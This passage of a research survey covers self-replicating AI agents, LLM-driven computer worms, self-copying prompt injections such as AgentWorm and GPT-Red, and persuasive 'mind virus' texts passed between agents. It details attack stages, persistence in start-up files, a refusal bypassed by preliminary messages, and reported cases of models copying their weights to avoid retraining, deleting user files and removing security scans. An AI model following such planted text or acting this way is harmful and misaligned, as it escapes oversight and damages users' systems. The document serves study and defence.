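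According to The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026), critics replied that the experiments were simplified, ran the controlling model elsewhere and did not show self-replication. If the controlling model runs in a data centre, shutting it off there stops the spread, whereas the warning concerns a system with no central point to shut off. This objection weakens the forecast less, because the forecast already allows for small models being unable to do the whole job yet. The forecast depends on whether the past rate of improvement continues and whether success in simplified tests carries over to devices in people's homes.

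### Ability, inclination and real defences

All the Palisade runs began with an instruction to replicate, so the results show what a model can do when told to, but not whether it would try unprompted. Air and colleagues cite other work on models' inclination to replicate, and the results vary with the situation. In a 2025 study by Zhang and colleagues, more than half of the models tested attempted to replicate when they were under operational pressure and had access to a cluster of machines. In a 2024 experiment, researchers trained Claude 3 Opus on documents indicating that it would be retrained to comply with harmful requests. It then took an apparent chance to copy out its weights in 35–80% of trials, compared with 0.5% in the control condition. The UK AI Security Institute has seen no spontaneous attempts in its evaluations.

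Some models will try to copy themselves when researchers give them a strong reason and an easy opportunity. This is weaker than a persistent tendency to try to escape, but it still matters because long autonomous tasks can also give models such reasons.

Whether an AI system is inclined to copy itself matters less if a person tells it to. Experts who spoke to Live Science for *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* were more worried about criminals using agents to automate known hacking techniques than about AI going out of control on its own. This seems right for the near term, because a criminal can choose a small public model and avoid the hardest step in the rogue-AI scenario, getting a large secret model out of a well-guarded company.

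Real defences would make self-copying harder. Palisade's targets had no intrusion detection or other protective layers, and they stored login details where a real web application rarely would. Jamieson O'Reilly, an offensive security specialist quoted in Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, compared many of the test environments to "soft jelly" and said the outcome might look far less scary in a company with even medium monitoring.

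Monitoring could notice an AI system copying Qwen3.5-122B, since the copy involves moving about 119 gigabytes. Air and colleagues respond that large model transfers are routine at organisations that own GPU servers, and that a copy took only 30 to 60 minutes in their tests, while companies typically take days to detect an intrusion. These studies do not settle whether defenders would notice in time, because nobody was defending the targets.

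### A worm that runs on the machines it takes over

A computer worm is malicious software that spreads from machine to machine without human help. Traditional worms carry a fixed method of entry, so people can stop them by repairing the flaw they use. In June 2026, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, a team led from the University of Toronto, described a worm that uses a language model to work out a different approach for each machine (*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*). They withheld the model's name and other details that could help someone build such a worm. They say only that the model is open-weight, dates from 2025 and fits on a single GPU.

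The test network imitated a company's, with 33 virtual machines that included Linux and Windows servers, workstations and connected devices. Five counted as having a GPU. Every machine had at least one planted weakness, and none ran antivirus or other active defences. The researchers released the worm from one machine, left it alone for seven days, and repeated this 15 times. The agent could alter its own code, so its logs might be unreliable, and the researchers also checked the machines directly.

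On average, the worm installed working copies of itself on about 62% of the network, or roughly 20 machines. It took about five days to reach half the network. In one run, it reached 27 machines over five generations of copies.

| Stage | Attempts that got this far | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Attack begun | 954 | |
| Correct weakness identified | 785 | 82% |
| Full control gained | 346 | 44% |
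| New copy running | 306 | 88% |

About one attempt in three produced a new copy. The worm compensated by retrying, often from a different machine. If each attempt had an independent one-in-three chance of success, three attempts would be enough for about 70% of machines. In practice, some machines were much harder to infect than others, and about 13 still had no copy after a week.

When the agent failed to gain control, it had usually identified the weakness correctly but then written faulty code. Better models should make fewer such mistakes. The agent could also use information newer than its training. On three extra machines with weaknesses that became public in April and May 2026, it gained full control in 41 of 67 attempts. But the high installation rate depended heavily on special tools, which the researchers built because the model kept making errors in that step without them.

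In the main runs, the worm didn't have to set up its own model. Every agent sent its questions to a shared pool so that the researchers could run several copies of the network at once with 30 GPUs. When they tested setup separately, the worm installed the model and launched a working copy in 22 of 32 attempts. Guan and colleagues say that the shared pool does not inflate how far the worm spread, but that the times may be optimistic.

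The test network also made it easier for the worm to spread. Any machine could reach any other, which the researchers call a worst case, and they expect even basic division of the network to limit the spread substantially. If most machines were well maintained, the worm would have to spend much of its time on targets it couldn't enter. The researchers gave it no means of hiding, and it left consistent traces that monitoring software could look for. Cheek (2026), in *Autonomous AI worms mark a new era of adaptive cyberattacks*, calls the worm a confirmation and not a breakthrough. That is fair, because the prototype's separate abilities were already known, although earlier work had not shown them sustaining a spread across so varied a network.

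A company that offers a model as a service can refuse a request, limit how many a customer sends or close the account. Guan and colleagues point out that these controls do not affect their worm, because its model runs on captured hardware and no company handles its requests. An attacker who controls the machine can also get around the model's safety training. The victims pay for the computing, so the worm does not need income, as an escaped model renting its own servers would.

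An AI agent doesn't need a motive of its own to replicate. Nicolas Papernot, who led the research, told AFP in an interview that a human launches the agent, which can then replicate (*Why AI makes computer worms harder to stop*, eNCA, 2026).

### Why the worm is an intermediate case

Like an escaped model, the worm runs on computers whose owners never agreed to it, and switching off any one machine would not stop it. But its model was free to download, so the worm would spread just as well even if a developer protected its own secret weights perfectly.

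Most of the machines never received the model's weights. A copy on a machine without a GPU consists of the worm's program and instructions, and it sends prompts to a captured machine that can run the model. If that machine goes down, the copy can switch to another. The weights must be somewhere in the network, but the worm can spread without copying them to every machine.

This makes the way the worm spreads more like context-borne spread, but the worm still has to break into each computer, while a self-replicating instruction needs only an agent that will follow it.

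Removing the worm is also partly like removing harmful instructions that spread as text. Deleting it from one machine may not be enough, because surviving copies can reinfect that machine, much as a deleted note can return from a colleague's handover file. Fixing the vulnerability that let it in helps, but unlike a traditional worm, it may find another. And because it uses a public model, there are no stolen weights to recover.

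## Experiments with instructions that copy themselves between agents

Other researchers have built attacks that, unlike the Toronto team's worm, spread without breaking into computers. An outsider plants a message, and the agents that read it use the tools their owners gave them to copy it to other agents.

Cohen, Bitton and Nassi first demonstrated self-copying instructions in 2024 with Morris II, named after the Morris worm of 1988. It targeted email assistants that search a store of old messages when drafting replies. An assistant that retrieved a poisoned email could copy the poisoned text into its reply and send it to the recipient. IBM's *Researchers develop malicious AI 'worm' targeting generative AI systems* reports that the team tested Morris II on ChatGPT, Gemini and the open-source model LLaVA, and that the worm could also extract personal data from emails. Later in 2024, Lee and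 Tiwari's *Prompt Infection* showed similar copying between agents that cooperate on a task and message one another directly.

According to *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (Zha and Wang, 2026), neither attack persisted from one session to the next. *AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) adds that Morris II never gained lasting control of the assistant and stopped spreading once the assistant no longer retrieved the poisoned email.

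Agents have changed a lot since then. OpenClaw, the framework whose agents can rewrite their own start-up files, had more than 40,000 active instances by April 2026. It connects to over 50 messaging platforms, and its agents can run commands, browse the web and install "skills", add-on packages that users share through a public marketplace. A planted message can therefore reach an agent in more ways and make it misuse more tools.

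### How a passing message becomes a standing instruction

The newer attacks have three stages. In the first, the text arrives in a group chat, on a web page or inside a skill. This is ordinary prompt injection, and if the agent ignores the text, the text is gone when the session ends.

In the second stage, persistence, the agent writes the text, or its own version of it, into a file that the software loads later. Zha and Wang treat writing to such a file as equivalent to scheduling a future read, so the attacker doesn't need to send the message again. The text then reaches later sessions as a standing instruction, like the note about river poems, and the agent has no reason to reconsider whether to follow it.

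In the third stage, onward transmission, the agent adds the stored text to messages it would have sent anyway, because the text includes an instruction to pass it on. Some frameworks also wake the agent on a timer, called a heartbeat, to check a file of pending tasks. If the text is in that file, the agent can read it and send it on without anyone opening a session.

Zha and Wang separated the last two stages by removing permissions from agents in one framework. An agent without permission to send messages stored the text but could not send it, while one without permission to write files passed the text on but kept no copy.

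Persistence speeds the spread because k, the number of agents that an affected agent reaches, grows with the time it stays affected. Suppose an agent meets two new agents a day and passes the text to each with probability 0.4. If the text lasts one day, the agent produces 0.8 new cases on average and the spread dies out. If it stays in a start-up file for ten days, the agent produces an average of eight new cases.

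### AgentWorm

Zhang and colleagues, whose earlier versions of the paper call the attack ClawWorm, tested it on unmodified OpenClaw software in an isolated network. They began each trial by planting the text in one agent's start-up file, then measured whether that agent could pass it to a healthy one. It had three routes for doing so:

- Sharing a link to a web page that held the text.
- Recommending a malicious skill from the marketplace.
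- Sending the text directly, with a request to adopt it.

They tested each route with three payloads. One collected information about the host machine, one wasted computing resources, and one fetched further commands from the attacker's website. They ran 50 trials for every combination of route, payload and model, or 2,250 across five models. A trial succeeded only if the second agent stored the text, carried out the payload after a restart and then included the text in its answer to a routine prompt.

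| Model | Web link | Skill | Direct message | All routes | All routes, first attempt only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax-M2.5 | 66% | 91% | 96% | 84% | 62% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 73% | 89% | 71% | 78% | 54% |
| GLM-5 | 39% | 90% | 39% | 56% | 48% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 42% | 87% | 39% | 56% | 46% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 37% | 53% | 31% | 40% | 22% |
| Five models together | 51% | 82% | 55% | 63% | 46% |

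The last two columns differ because the affected agent could make up to three attempts on each target, with up to eight turns per attempt. Its follow-up messages used some persuasion, but only to get the target to copy a fixed text. A test that exposed each model to the text only once would have made the models look noticeably safer, especially DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi-K2.5.

Skills were the most effective route overall, and the only one that GLM-5 and Nemotron-3-Super did little to resist. But Zhang and colleagues list pre-installed skill packages among the parts of the experiment they scripted, so the 82% may mainly show that agents follow a skill's setup instructions, and may be weaker evidence of whether they would choose to install a stranger's skill.

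Zhang and colleagues' figures suggest that the attack's success depends on its payload, although they conclude that it does not. Across all models and routes, the attack succeeded in 69% of trials when it collected information about the machine and in 57% when it fetched commands from a website. For GLM-5 on the direct route, the same change reduced success from 62% to 16%. Some models evidently respond differently depending on what a text tells them to do, so a more dangerous text may spread less easily among agents that use those models.

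When a payload fails, the text can still spread. Kimi-K2.5 stored the text in 65% of trials and passed it on in 55%, but carried out the payload in only 48%, often because it refused to run the command after the restart. Zhang and colleagues call agents that pass the text on without running the payload "asymptomatic carriers". The text still contains the payload, and the next agent may use a model that runs it. A company that looked only for harmful actions would miss these carriers.

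None of the agents removed the text on their own. In 90 further trials with five restarts each, the text was still in the start-up file every time. The agents carried out the payload after 78% to 90% of restarts, depending on the route.

### How far the text travelled

The 2,250 main trials ended when the second agent sent the text, so they didn't test whether a third agent would adopt it. To measure longer spread, Zhang and colleagues ran 90 chains of up to five hops, which appear to have used Minimax-M2.5, the study's default and most compliant model. The chains averaged 4.8 hops through skills, 4.1 through web links and 3.0 through direct messages.

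The direct route did worst because a model had to write out the text at each hop. An order from a coordinator turned into a suggestion from a colleague, and the directions about which file to change became vaguer. Zhang and colleagues put the success rate on this route at 74% per hop. A constant rate of 74% would give an average of only about 2.2 hops, so later hops probably failed more often than earlier ones. But the web-link chains show a similar gap even though their text did not change, so the rewording may not fully explain the gap.

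An attacker who spreads instructions through a link or a skill keeps the text exact over any number of hops, but depends on a web page or marketplace listing that someone can take down. If agents instead copy the text itself, there is no such page or listing to remove, but the text tends to degrade as it spreads.

Zhang and colleagues also projected how the text would spread among 40,000 agents if each met five others per cycle. With Minimax-M2.5, each affected agent would at first affect 4.2 others per cycle, and the spread would near its maximum within seven or eight cycles. Even with Kimi-K2.5, about 95% of agents would end up affected if owners cleaned 5% of affected agents per cycle. If owners cleaned half, between 37% and 58% of agents would remain affected, depending on the model.

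These projections depend heavily on the assumed number of contacts, which the researchers did not measure. The same calculation shows the outbreak dying out if each agent met only one other per cycle and owners cleaned half the cases. The projections also assume that agents mix evenly and that the success rate stays constant, although the team's direct-message chains suggest that the rate can fall.

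An adapted version of the attack also worked on Hermes Agent, a separately developed framework. In 60 trials, it succeeded 57% of the time with Minimax-M2.5, compared with 91% for the skill route on OpenClaw. The attack was harder on Hermes because it scans skills before installing them and loads their full contents only when they are needed in a conversation.

Zhang and colleagues expect instructions to spread more slowly outside their experiments. Their test channels carried few messages besides the attack. In a busy group chat, other messages would compete for the agent's attention, and a person might notice one agent telling another to rewrite its configuration. They also used fixed wordings for the attack and did not test which parts of the text mattered. But the default settings they tested look realistic, because none of the 50 users' configuration files they found restricted commands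 or turned on OpenClaw's sandbox.

### Spread across several frameworks

In May 2026 Zha and Wang reported a similar attack on three open-source frameworks, whose names they withheld while the maintainers worked on fixes. They first wrote a program that searches a framework's source code for places where an agent can store material that the software later puts into a model's context. It found 31 such places, of which 26 fed into the user's turn of the conversation and five into the system prompt.

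The researchers then sent one message from an ordinary account and let the agents run without intervening. The text travelled three hops within each framework, and three hops along a chain that crossed from one framework to another. The researchers did not adapt the text for each framework, and the agents needed to share only a messaging channel.

The attack succeeded in 100% of tests with both models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini-2.5-Flash, over one hop and over several. However, Zha and Wang do not give the number of trials. The true success rate could plausibly be as low as 74% if they ran ten trials, or 37% if they ran three. The study is good evidence that a text can cross between frameworks, but it doesn't establish how often that would happen.

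Zha and Wang's work also suggests that the fading in AgentWorm's direct-message chains can be reduced. They used one model to propose texts, another to imitate how agents summarise and paraphrase, and a third to judge whether the instruction to store the text and pass it on had survived. The texts they selected survived better than unoptimised ones, though they report only the direction of this effect, not its size.

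Files that fed into the user's turn produced higher compliance than those that fed into the system prompt, even though models are supposed to give system messages more authority. Zha and Wang suggest that models read the user's turn as a direct command and pay more attention to text near the end of their context. They report the difference only as "high" against "lower", so it needs further testing. If it is confirmed, planted text could be more dangerous in a task list than in the file that defines an agent's character.

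In another test, an affected agent that could only handle files and send messages passed the text to an agent that could run code, which carried out the attacker's instructions. Limiting one agent's tools therefore does not limit the harm a text can do if that agent can message more powerful agents. Zha and Wang also got an affected agent to send out its own system prompt and files from its workspace.

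The researchers ran all their experiments on their own test accounts and do not claim that every installation of these frameworks is vulnerable. The danger depends on which channels an agent reads, what it is allowed to do and whether it can write to the files in question.

### OpenAI's automated attacker

OpenAI found self-replicating instructions in its own models by training another model to look for weaknesses. *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes this attacker, which learns by playing against a group of defending models in simulated scenarios. In each scenario, the attacker controls something a defender will read, such as part of an email, file or web page. Training rewards the attacker when its injected instructions work, and rewards the defenders for resisting them and finishing their task. In one comparison against GPT-5.1, GPT-Red found successful attacks in 84% of scenarios, compared with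 13% for human attackers.

On 25 September 2026 OpenAI published a post titled "Self-replicating prompt injections exist". Cross (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections*, dates the discovery to 27 June. According to CBINEWS's *AI版蠕虫攻击现身* (2026), a Chinese trade news report, OpenAI had given the attacker the additional goal of making the target repeat the injection where others could read it. The search was therefore aimed at self-copying, so its success shows that such injections can be found, but not that prompt injections tend to become self-replicating by chance.

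OpenAI's examples cover several of the channels through which text can spread:

- Email. An agent asked to answer a message followed a hidden instruction and included the whole message in its reply, so that the instruction went to the recipient.
- Files. An agent that read a false system warning deleted a folder of reports and then copied the attack into a file. In another case, an agent removed a security scan from a build script.
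- Slack. An agent followed a series of messages that led it away from its task, and it ended by sending messages for the attacker and reposting the injection.

Cross points out that these examples show one agent reproducing the text, but not a second agent picking it up. They are therefore weaker evidence of spread than the three-hop and five-hop chains, though they involve newer models. OpenAI saw no effect outside simulated tool calls in training and evaluation. IT之家's *从沙箱逃逸到AI“蠕虫”，OpenAI上线新站披露多起智能体失控事件* (2026), a Chinese technology news report, likewise says no real-world case was known. OpenAI said it published because the type of attack was new.

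CBINEWS reports that in the email and file cases, both the attacker and the target were built on GPT-5.4-mini, a small model. In the Slack case, the target was GPT-5.5, and the attack came from another copy of GPT-5.5 running in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. Since a general-purpose model could find a self-replicating attack on an equally capable model, keeping GPT-Red private does not stop outsiders from finding such attacks.

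Some coverage went well beyond the finding. 华尔街见闻 claimed in the headline of *OpenAI自曝：AI模型或已在全网秘密植入自我复制提示词，训练已被迫叫停* that models may already have secretly planted self-replicating prompts across the web. The article links OpenAI's report to a television remark by Andrew Yang, a former US presidential candidate, that one laboratory leader believed something like this had happened during training. OpenAI's finding does not confirm this, because it concerns attacks inside simulated tasks.

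### Chosen attackers, cooperative settings and older models

In all of these experiments, researchers wrote the text or set up the search that produced it, so the results are evidence about attacks more than about spontaneous text. Even for attacks, the AgentWorm success rates may be too low, because Zhang and colleagues did not search for the wording that spreads best. But their affected agents could pursue a target for up to 24 turns without a person interrupting, which pushes the rates up. Nobody has measured which effect is larger.

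The lack of human readers probably matters most in group chats, where one suspicious person could warn everyone else. It matters less where agents mainly write for other agents, or where a timer starts the exchange overnight. An experiment that included people doing their normal work would help show how much protection they provide.

The experiments are also limited by the models they tested. Four of the five in the AgentWorm experiments were among the ten models that OpenClaw users ran most in March 2026 through OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many models. They were a reasonable sample of that market, but none of the five came from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Zha and Wang tested small models from OpenAI and Google that newer ones have since replaced. The best evidence about a stronger model is the single Slack example with GPT-5.5.

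Newer models may resist such instructions much better. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol, which it had trained against GPT-Red's attacks, scored above 97% on several tests of prompt injection through developer tools and web pages. If self-replicating text succeeded in 3% of cases, each affected agent would have to reach more than 33 others for the text to multiply. Few agents would reach that many in one session, but an agent with the text in its start-up file might over several months. A new type of attack could also succeed more often than the ones in the tests.

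Owners also will not all switch to the most resistant model. Zhang and colleagues assume five contacts per cycle and report an 84% success rate for Minimax-M2.5. If a quarter of agents ran a model that vulnerable and the rest resisted completely, each affected agent would still produce 5 × 0.84 × 0.25 = 1.05 new cases per cycle, just enough for the text to keep spreading if nobody removed it. This assumes that the agents mix evenly. If a company ran the same cheap, vulnerable model for all its agents, the text could spread inside that company even if such models were rare everywhere else.

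## Experiments in which agents persuade one another to adopt a goal

The AgentWorm attack spread when agents copied a fixed text. A goal could also spread without exact copying, if each agent that adopted it argued for it in its own words. In August 2026 Papadopoulos and colleagues, a team from Anthropic, its fellows programme and the Swiss university EPFL, published experiments on this kind of spread. The experiments tested whether agents could persuade one another to adopt a goal, whether the goal would survive retelling, and what the persuaded agents would then do.

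The experiments used either a small team whose members stayed in contact while they worked or a chain of short meetings between agents that had not met before.

### A team of six coding agents

In the first setting, six agents run for 30 turns each. Five of them take programming tasks from a queue, work in a shared folder and can message one another. The sixth has the goal in its system prompt and can only send messages, so the goal has to start spreading through conversation. This agent can message everyone in the easier layout, but only one other agent in the harder one, and that agent would have to convert the rest.

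The researchers tried two fairly harmless causes, the welfare of whales and of AI systems, and two harmful ones, AI supremacy over humans and world dominance by a single country (China, Germany or the United States).

To find wordings that spread, the researchers had Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open-weight model, rewrite drafts over about nine generations. They scored each draft by running it four times, and lowered the score of any draft that was too similar to a better one. They chose an open model because Claude models refused to do the rewriting.

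The researchers use each agent's private memory file to judge whether it has adopted the goal. Near the end of a run, the software warns each agent that its context is about to disappear and gives it one last turn to write down what matters. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then reads the file and scores it from 0 to 3. Only a 3 counts as infection. An agent that only repeats a story about whales scores 1, while one that scores 3 has adopted the cause as its own, for example by building a tool for whale research or proposing conservation measures.

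This demanding standard is needed because the agents' instructions invite them to record teammates' ideas in that same file. The researchers also tried scoring the agents' conversations, but agents sometimes played along in their messages without adopting the goal.

The harmless causes spread on both Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. The harmful ones spread only on Gemini, as every search for a harmful text that would spread on Haiku failed. Far fewer agents took up any cause in the harder layout, mostly because the first convert failed to convert anyone else. Much of the success in the easier layout therefore came from a single hop, with one persistent agent persuading five listeners directly.

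The converted agents acted on their new goals. Haiku agents that adopted the whale cause wrote code for translating whale calls and planned to contact researchers, though they had no email access. Gemini agents that adopted AI supremacy wrote manifestos, edited a start-up script so that the message would reappear, and wrote a program to insert it into other files. They also discussed how to convert or "purge" agents that had not joined. Pairs of agents that had both started without the goal sometimes began such discussions too.

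The most serious action the researchers tracked was sending a command over the network. This happened in 1 of 20 trials and did no damage. In the case they describe, the command went to the service that holds the cloud machine's settings. With so few trials, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1% to 25%, so the result shows that escalation can happen but gives little indication of how often.

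### A chain of strangers

The second setting simulates agents that meet over the internet. Each agent has its own computer with an empty memory file and an editable SOUL.md file like OpenClaw's. Two agents start out connected to each other, with ten turns each, and may talk or ignore each other. The software then wipes their contexts and restarts any agent that took up the text, connecting it to a new stranger. The agent's files are its only record of what happened before.

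If a text spread well, the number of affected agents would soon be too large to simulate. The researchers therefore fixed the number of meetings at each hop and divided them among the agents affected at the previous hop. For example, if 20 meetings produce ten newly affected agents, the success rate at that hop is 50%, and each of those agents gets two of the next 20 meetings. A language model judged whether the new agent's files carried the text and would probably lead it to pass the text on.

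For beliefs, the researchers also asked the affected agents questions that did not mention the cause directly. In one, a user planning to shut down a fleet of outdated AI agents asked for tips. An agent that had adopted the AI welfare cause would object or at least hesitate.

The texts that had worked in the coding team mostly did poorly here. Those for AI supremacy and German dominance failed to convert even the first stranger. Three others lasted ten hops, but the agents' answers showed little of the original belief. So the researchers repeated the search in the chain, over two hops at a time, and rewarded texts for preserving the belief as well as for spreading. Some of the new texts kept their message mostly intact for ten hops, but others spread just as well after losing it.

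The AI supremacy text, for example, softened until the agents were maintaining a framework and waiting for humans to tell them what to do with it. A text about American dominance turned into a reminder that agents depend on Linux computers. The AI welfare text lost its position on rights, and only the practice of treating the next agent as a real mind remained.

Papadopoulos and colleagues give two reasons for this drift. Agents merge the new text with what is already in SOUL.md, which by default contains an instruction to be helpful, and each retelling tends to move the message towards something the agents find more acceptable. This is mildly reassuring about harmful goals, because the harmful part tends to be lost. But it makes the number of affected agents a poor measure of the danger unless someone checks how the text has changed.

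The search eventually produced texts that avoided the drift by asking agents to copy them word for word. Gemini agents often agreed to overwrite SOUL.md with the text, while Haiku agents were more reluctant and kept it in separate files. The most durable persuasive texts were thus self-replicating instructions with a belief attached, which also makes them easier to find.

### Texts that ask for an action

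The researchers also evolved texts that ask an agent to take one of four specific actions: creating a file that advertises a cryptocurrency, altering a programming tool so that it marks every file the agent submits, deleting files from the user's home directory, or running an installation script from an unknown source.

All four spread on both Haiku and Gemini 3 Flash. Haiku had rejected every openly harmful ideology, yet it would delete a user's files when a text presented this as routine tidying. A model that refuses to endorse a harmful goal may still carry out a harmful step if the step is described as innocent. However, a text meant to make Haiku reveal secrets failed after repeated searches, and some agents that accepted the installation text read the script before deciding whether to run it.

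The main search had found no deletion text that worked on Haiku. Claude Code, running on Claude Opus 4.6, produced one that did by reading the transcripts of failed attempts and revising the text. It refused this task by default, but a few preliminary messages got around the refusal. The researchers found the next version, Opus 4.7, much more cautious. Whether such attacks succeed evidently depends on the model doing the searching as well as on the target.

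Where an affected agent stored the text made a large difference to what happened at its next meeting:

| Where the agent kept the text | Share of affected agents | New agent took it up | Affected agent failed to pass it on | New agent did not accept it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOUL.md, loaded into the system prompt | 88% | 55% | 23% | 22% |
| Another file | 12% | 17% | 68% | 14% |

Agents that had the text in a file other than SOUL.md often did not read it on waking, or dismissed it, so they never mentioned it to the stranger. When they did pass it on, strangers declined it about 45% of the time, compared with 29% when it came from an agent that kept it in SOUL.md.

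The threshold for growth is 1/p encounters, where p is the chance that an encounter succeeds. From these figures, p averages 0.88 × 0.55 + 0.12 × 0.17, or about 0.50, so the threshold is about two encounters. If agents could store the text only outside the system prompt and the 17% rate still held, the threshold would be about six.

Passing the threshold doesn't guarantee an outbreak. Suppose each affected agent meets three new agents and converts each with probability 0.5, for an average of 1.5 new cases. Let q be the probability that the spread from a single agent eventually dies out. For that to happen, each of the three meetings must either fail or convert an agent whose own spread dies out. This means q = (0.5 + 0.5q)³, which gives q ≈ 0.24, so about one introduction in four would die out by chance.

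The threshold of two assumes conditions that favour the text's spread. Every meeting in the chain is with an agent that does not yet have the text, but in a real network, more and more meetings would be with agents that already have it. The agents had little else to do, and the software put them in touch automatically. The 50% figure also comes from texts selected in a long search against the same models used in the test. The threshold would be higher in a population that included more resistant models.

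Persistence has the opposite effect, as it did with AgentWorm. How long an affected agent goes unnoticed could matter more than how persuasive the text is, but the chain experiment was not designed to measure that.

The calculation also treats p as fixed, which was roughly true for these texts. Their success rate dropped a little at the second hop and then stayed nearly level, because agents usually copied them exactly. In a longer test of 20 hops, all four texts survived, though some changed. A few agents added the name of the agent that had introduced the text or a list of those that had passed it on, or turned an order into a polite suggestion. When the researchers ran 50 meetings with each surviving version, some versions spread better than the originals.

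That would be natural selection, but the evidence for it is weak. With 50 meetings, a success rate can easily shift by seven percentage points by chance. The researchers also deleted everything except SOUL.md between hops to make the changes easier to follow, which removed other places where a text might have survived or faded.

### Which agents are susceptible

More capable models were not always more resistant. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was immune to all the action texts. Even when the researchers put one in its SOUL.md, the model refused to follow the text, removed it and warned the other agent. Gemini 3.1 Pro also resisted strongly, though less so when its SOUL.md was empty. But GPT-5.4, which had resisted AI supremacy in the coding team, was about as susceptible to the action texts as the much smaller Haiku.

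Some of these differences may come from the search. The texts had evolved against Haiku and Gemini 3 Flash, so another model could seem resistant only because nobody had searched for text that worked on it. The researchers tested this by searching directly against Sonnet 4.6, with an empty SOUL.md. This search also failed, even for harmless actions, because Sonnet objected to the self-copying itself.

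Agents with an empty SOUL.md and no task adopted the texts most readily. A fully written personality gave no protection, and one agent playing a pirate accepted the installation text in pirate dialect. Having work to do helped, mainly because affected agents became occupied with their project files and didn't pass the text on. That protection lasts only as long as the agent has work.

The strongest protection by far was a one-paragraph warning that the researchers added to SOUL.md. It described mind viruses and told the agent not to comply if anyone asked it to do something and pass the request on. The warning stopped the action texts completely. In many cases, the warned agent also persuaded the affected agent to clean up its own SOUL.md.

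The researchers then tried to defeat the warning by running the search against warned Haiku agents for 15 generations and more than 150 texts. No text got past the first hop. One re-evolved text, with a much subtler request to spread, made a single hop about 5% of the time. The warning worked so well because these texts stop spreading unless they include an open request to be passed on, which is what the warning describes.

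A warning might fail against a bias that spreads between agents, because the bias may make no request that an agent could recognise and refuse. *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents* (2026) points out that mind viruses had been optimised to spread, and cites other work in which a bias picked up in one session reached later agents through a shared memory store.

### Failure on a copy of a social network

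A post on a social network gets less of an agent's attention than a message in a private conversation. To test spread through posts, Papadopoulos and colleagues built a local imitation of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and had six agents fill it with posts and comments. They then placed an evolved text in the newest post and let a clean agent browse. If the agent saved the text in its files, they wiped its context, moved the site forward by two hours and woke the agent again to see what it would post.

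Some of the first agents to read the text adopted it, but extensive searches on Haiku and Gemini 3 Flash found no text that spread to a second agent. This was true even when the text was harmless and the agents had an empty SOUL.md. The agents were more suspicious of posts than of direct messages. When an affected agent did post, it mixed the text with the philosophical musings it had been reading, and little of the request remained.

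Only the hybrid with a script that overwrites SOUL.md partly succeeded. It completed one hop about 60% of the time on Gemini 3 Flash and about 5% of the time on GPT-5.4, and it failed on Haiku. The researchers did not test it over several hops.

The imitation differed from a real network in ways that could have limited the text's spread. When an affected agent woke again, it often recognised the same few names, which may have made it less likely to repeat its message to them. Papadopoulos and colleagues still think a text could spread more easily in their version than on the real site. In any case, the large contrast with the chain of strangers shows how much the 50% success rate depended on undivided attention.

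### Why so many of the texts sound alike

Many of the evolved texts refer to resonance, consciousness and survival across memory wipes, or describe the reader as a node in a network, whether the cause they promote is whales or national supremacy. Most of these themes were about as common when the researchers asked Kimi for fresh drafts without any selection, so their frequency in the evolved texts doesn't show that they help a text spread. Other models also used them when asked to write mind viruses, with Llama 3.3 as the main exception. Language models seem to associate this style with the idea of spreading, which would explain why it appears in the evolved texts.

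The mystical style appears to help a little. When the researchers had a model rewrite the texts in plain language, the harmful ones usually spread less well, perhaps because the tone had made them easier to accept. Some plain texts still spread well. A filter for terms like "resonance" and "node" would catch many of the texts in this study, but an attacker could avoid it.

### Bias passed on through unrelated text

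An agent might also influence another without asking it for anything. *Thought Virus* (Weckbecker, Müller and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a preference could pass along a chain of agents through messages that never mention it.

The method relies on the fact that telling a language model to love a certain number can change its answers to unrelated questions. The researchers tried every three-digit number on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, and picked those that made it most likely to name a chosen animal as its favourite. The number 613, for example, made it more likely to name the lion. They told the first of six agents to favour such a number and to spread that preference. Each agent in turn wrote to the next. Afterwards the researchers asked each agent for its favourite animal, and they discarded the conversations, under 1%, in which the chosen animal's name had come up.

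Discussing any number can shift a model's answers, so the fair comparison is with agents that had discussed a random number. On average, the selected numbers made the first agent name the lion about 20 times as often as random ones did. The ratio was five for the third agent and two for the sixth. The lion was one of the stronger results, and by the sixth agent the difference was statistically significant for only three of the ten animals.

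Weckbecker and colleagues also looked for harm. They found numbers that made the model more or less accurate on 684 multiple-choice questions about common misconceptions, then tested those numbers in a row of three agents. The third agent answered 74.2% of the questions correctly after conversations that began with a "truthful" number and 73.8% after those that began with a "deceitful" one. The difference is unlikely to be chance, but it amounts to about three questions. Having a conversation at all lowered accuracy far more, since the same model scored 78.7% with an ordinary prompt and no conversation. The paper's first subtitle included the phrase "viral misalignment", but its title in the listing for the machine-learning conference ICML, *Thought Virus*: Spreading Subliminal Biases, fits the results better.

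The subliminal bias weakens as it passes from agent to agent, unlike a mind virus, which can be as strong in the tenth agent as in the first because each agent it persuades receives the full text. A single biased source therefore cannot affect a large population through a long chain. The bias also depends on the model, so an agent running on a different model could receive the number and develop no liking for lions. But a monitor that checks messages for harmful content would not detect the bias, and an agent that receives messages from the same biased source every day might absorb more of it than these short conversations could pass on.

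### Models that change one another in conversation

Other studies look at how models change after interacting with one another when nobody is trying to spread anything in particular. For *Mitigating Misalignment Contagion by Steering with Implicit Traits*, Chang, Luss and colleagues (2026) ran more than 3,500 three-player games at IBM. In each of five rounds, the players talked and then chose whether to cooperate with or betray each of the others. In the prisoner's dilemma version, two players who cooperate get 3 points each, and two who betray each other get 1 each. If only one betrays, that player gets 5 and the other gets 0.

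Before and after each game, the researchers gave a player with ordinary instructions a yes-or-no questionnaire about its traits. In some games, all three players had the same ordinary instructions. In others, one opponent had instructions to value honesty and cooperation, and the other to win by any means, including deception. The table shows the average change over four antisocial traits, such as believing that the ends justify the means, in percentage points:

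| Model | Three ordinary players | One malicious and one benevolent opponent | The same opponents, with the system prompt repeated every turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | +14 | +23 | +34 |
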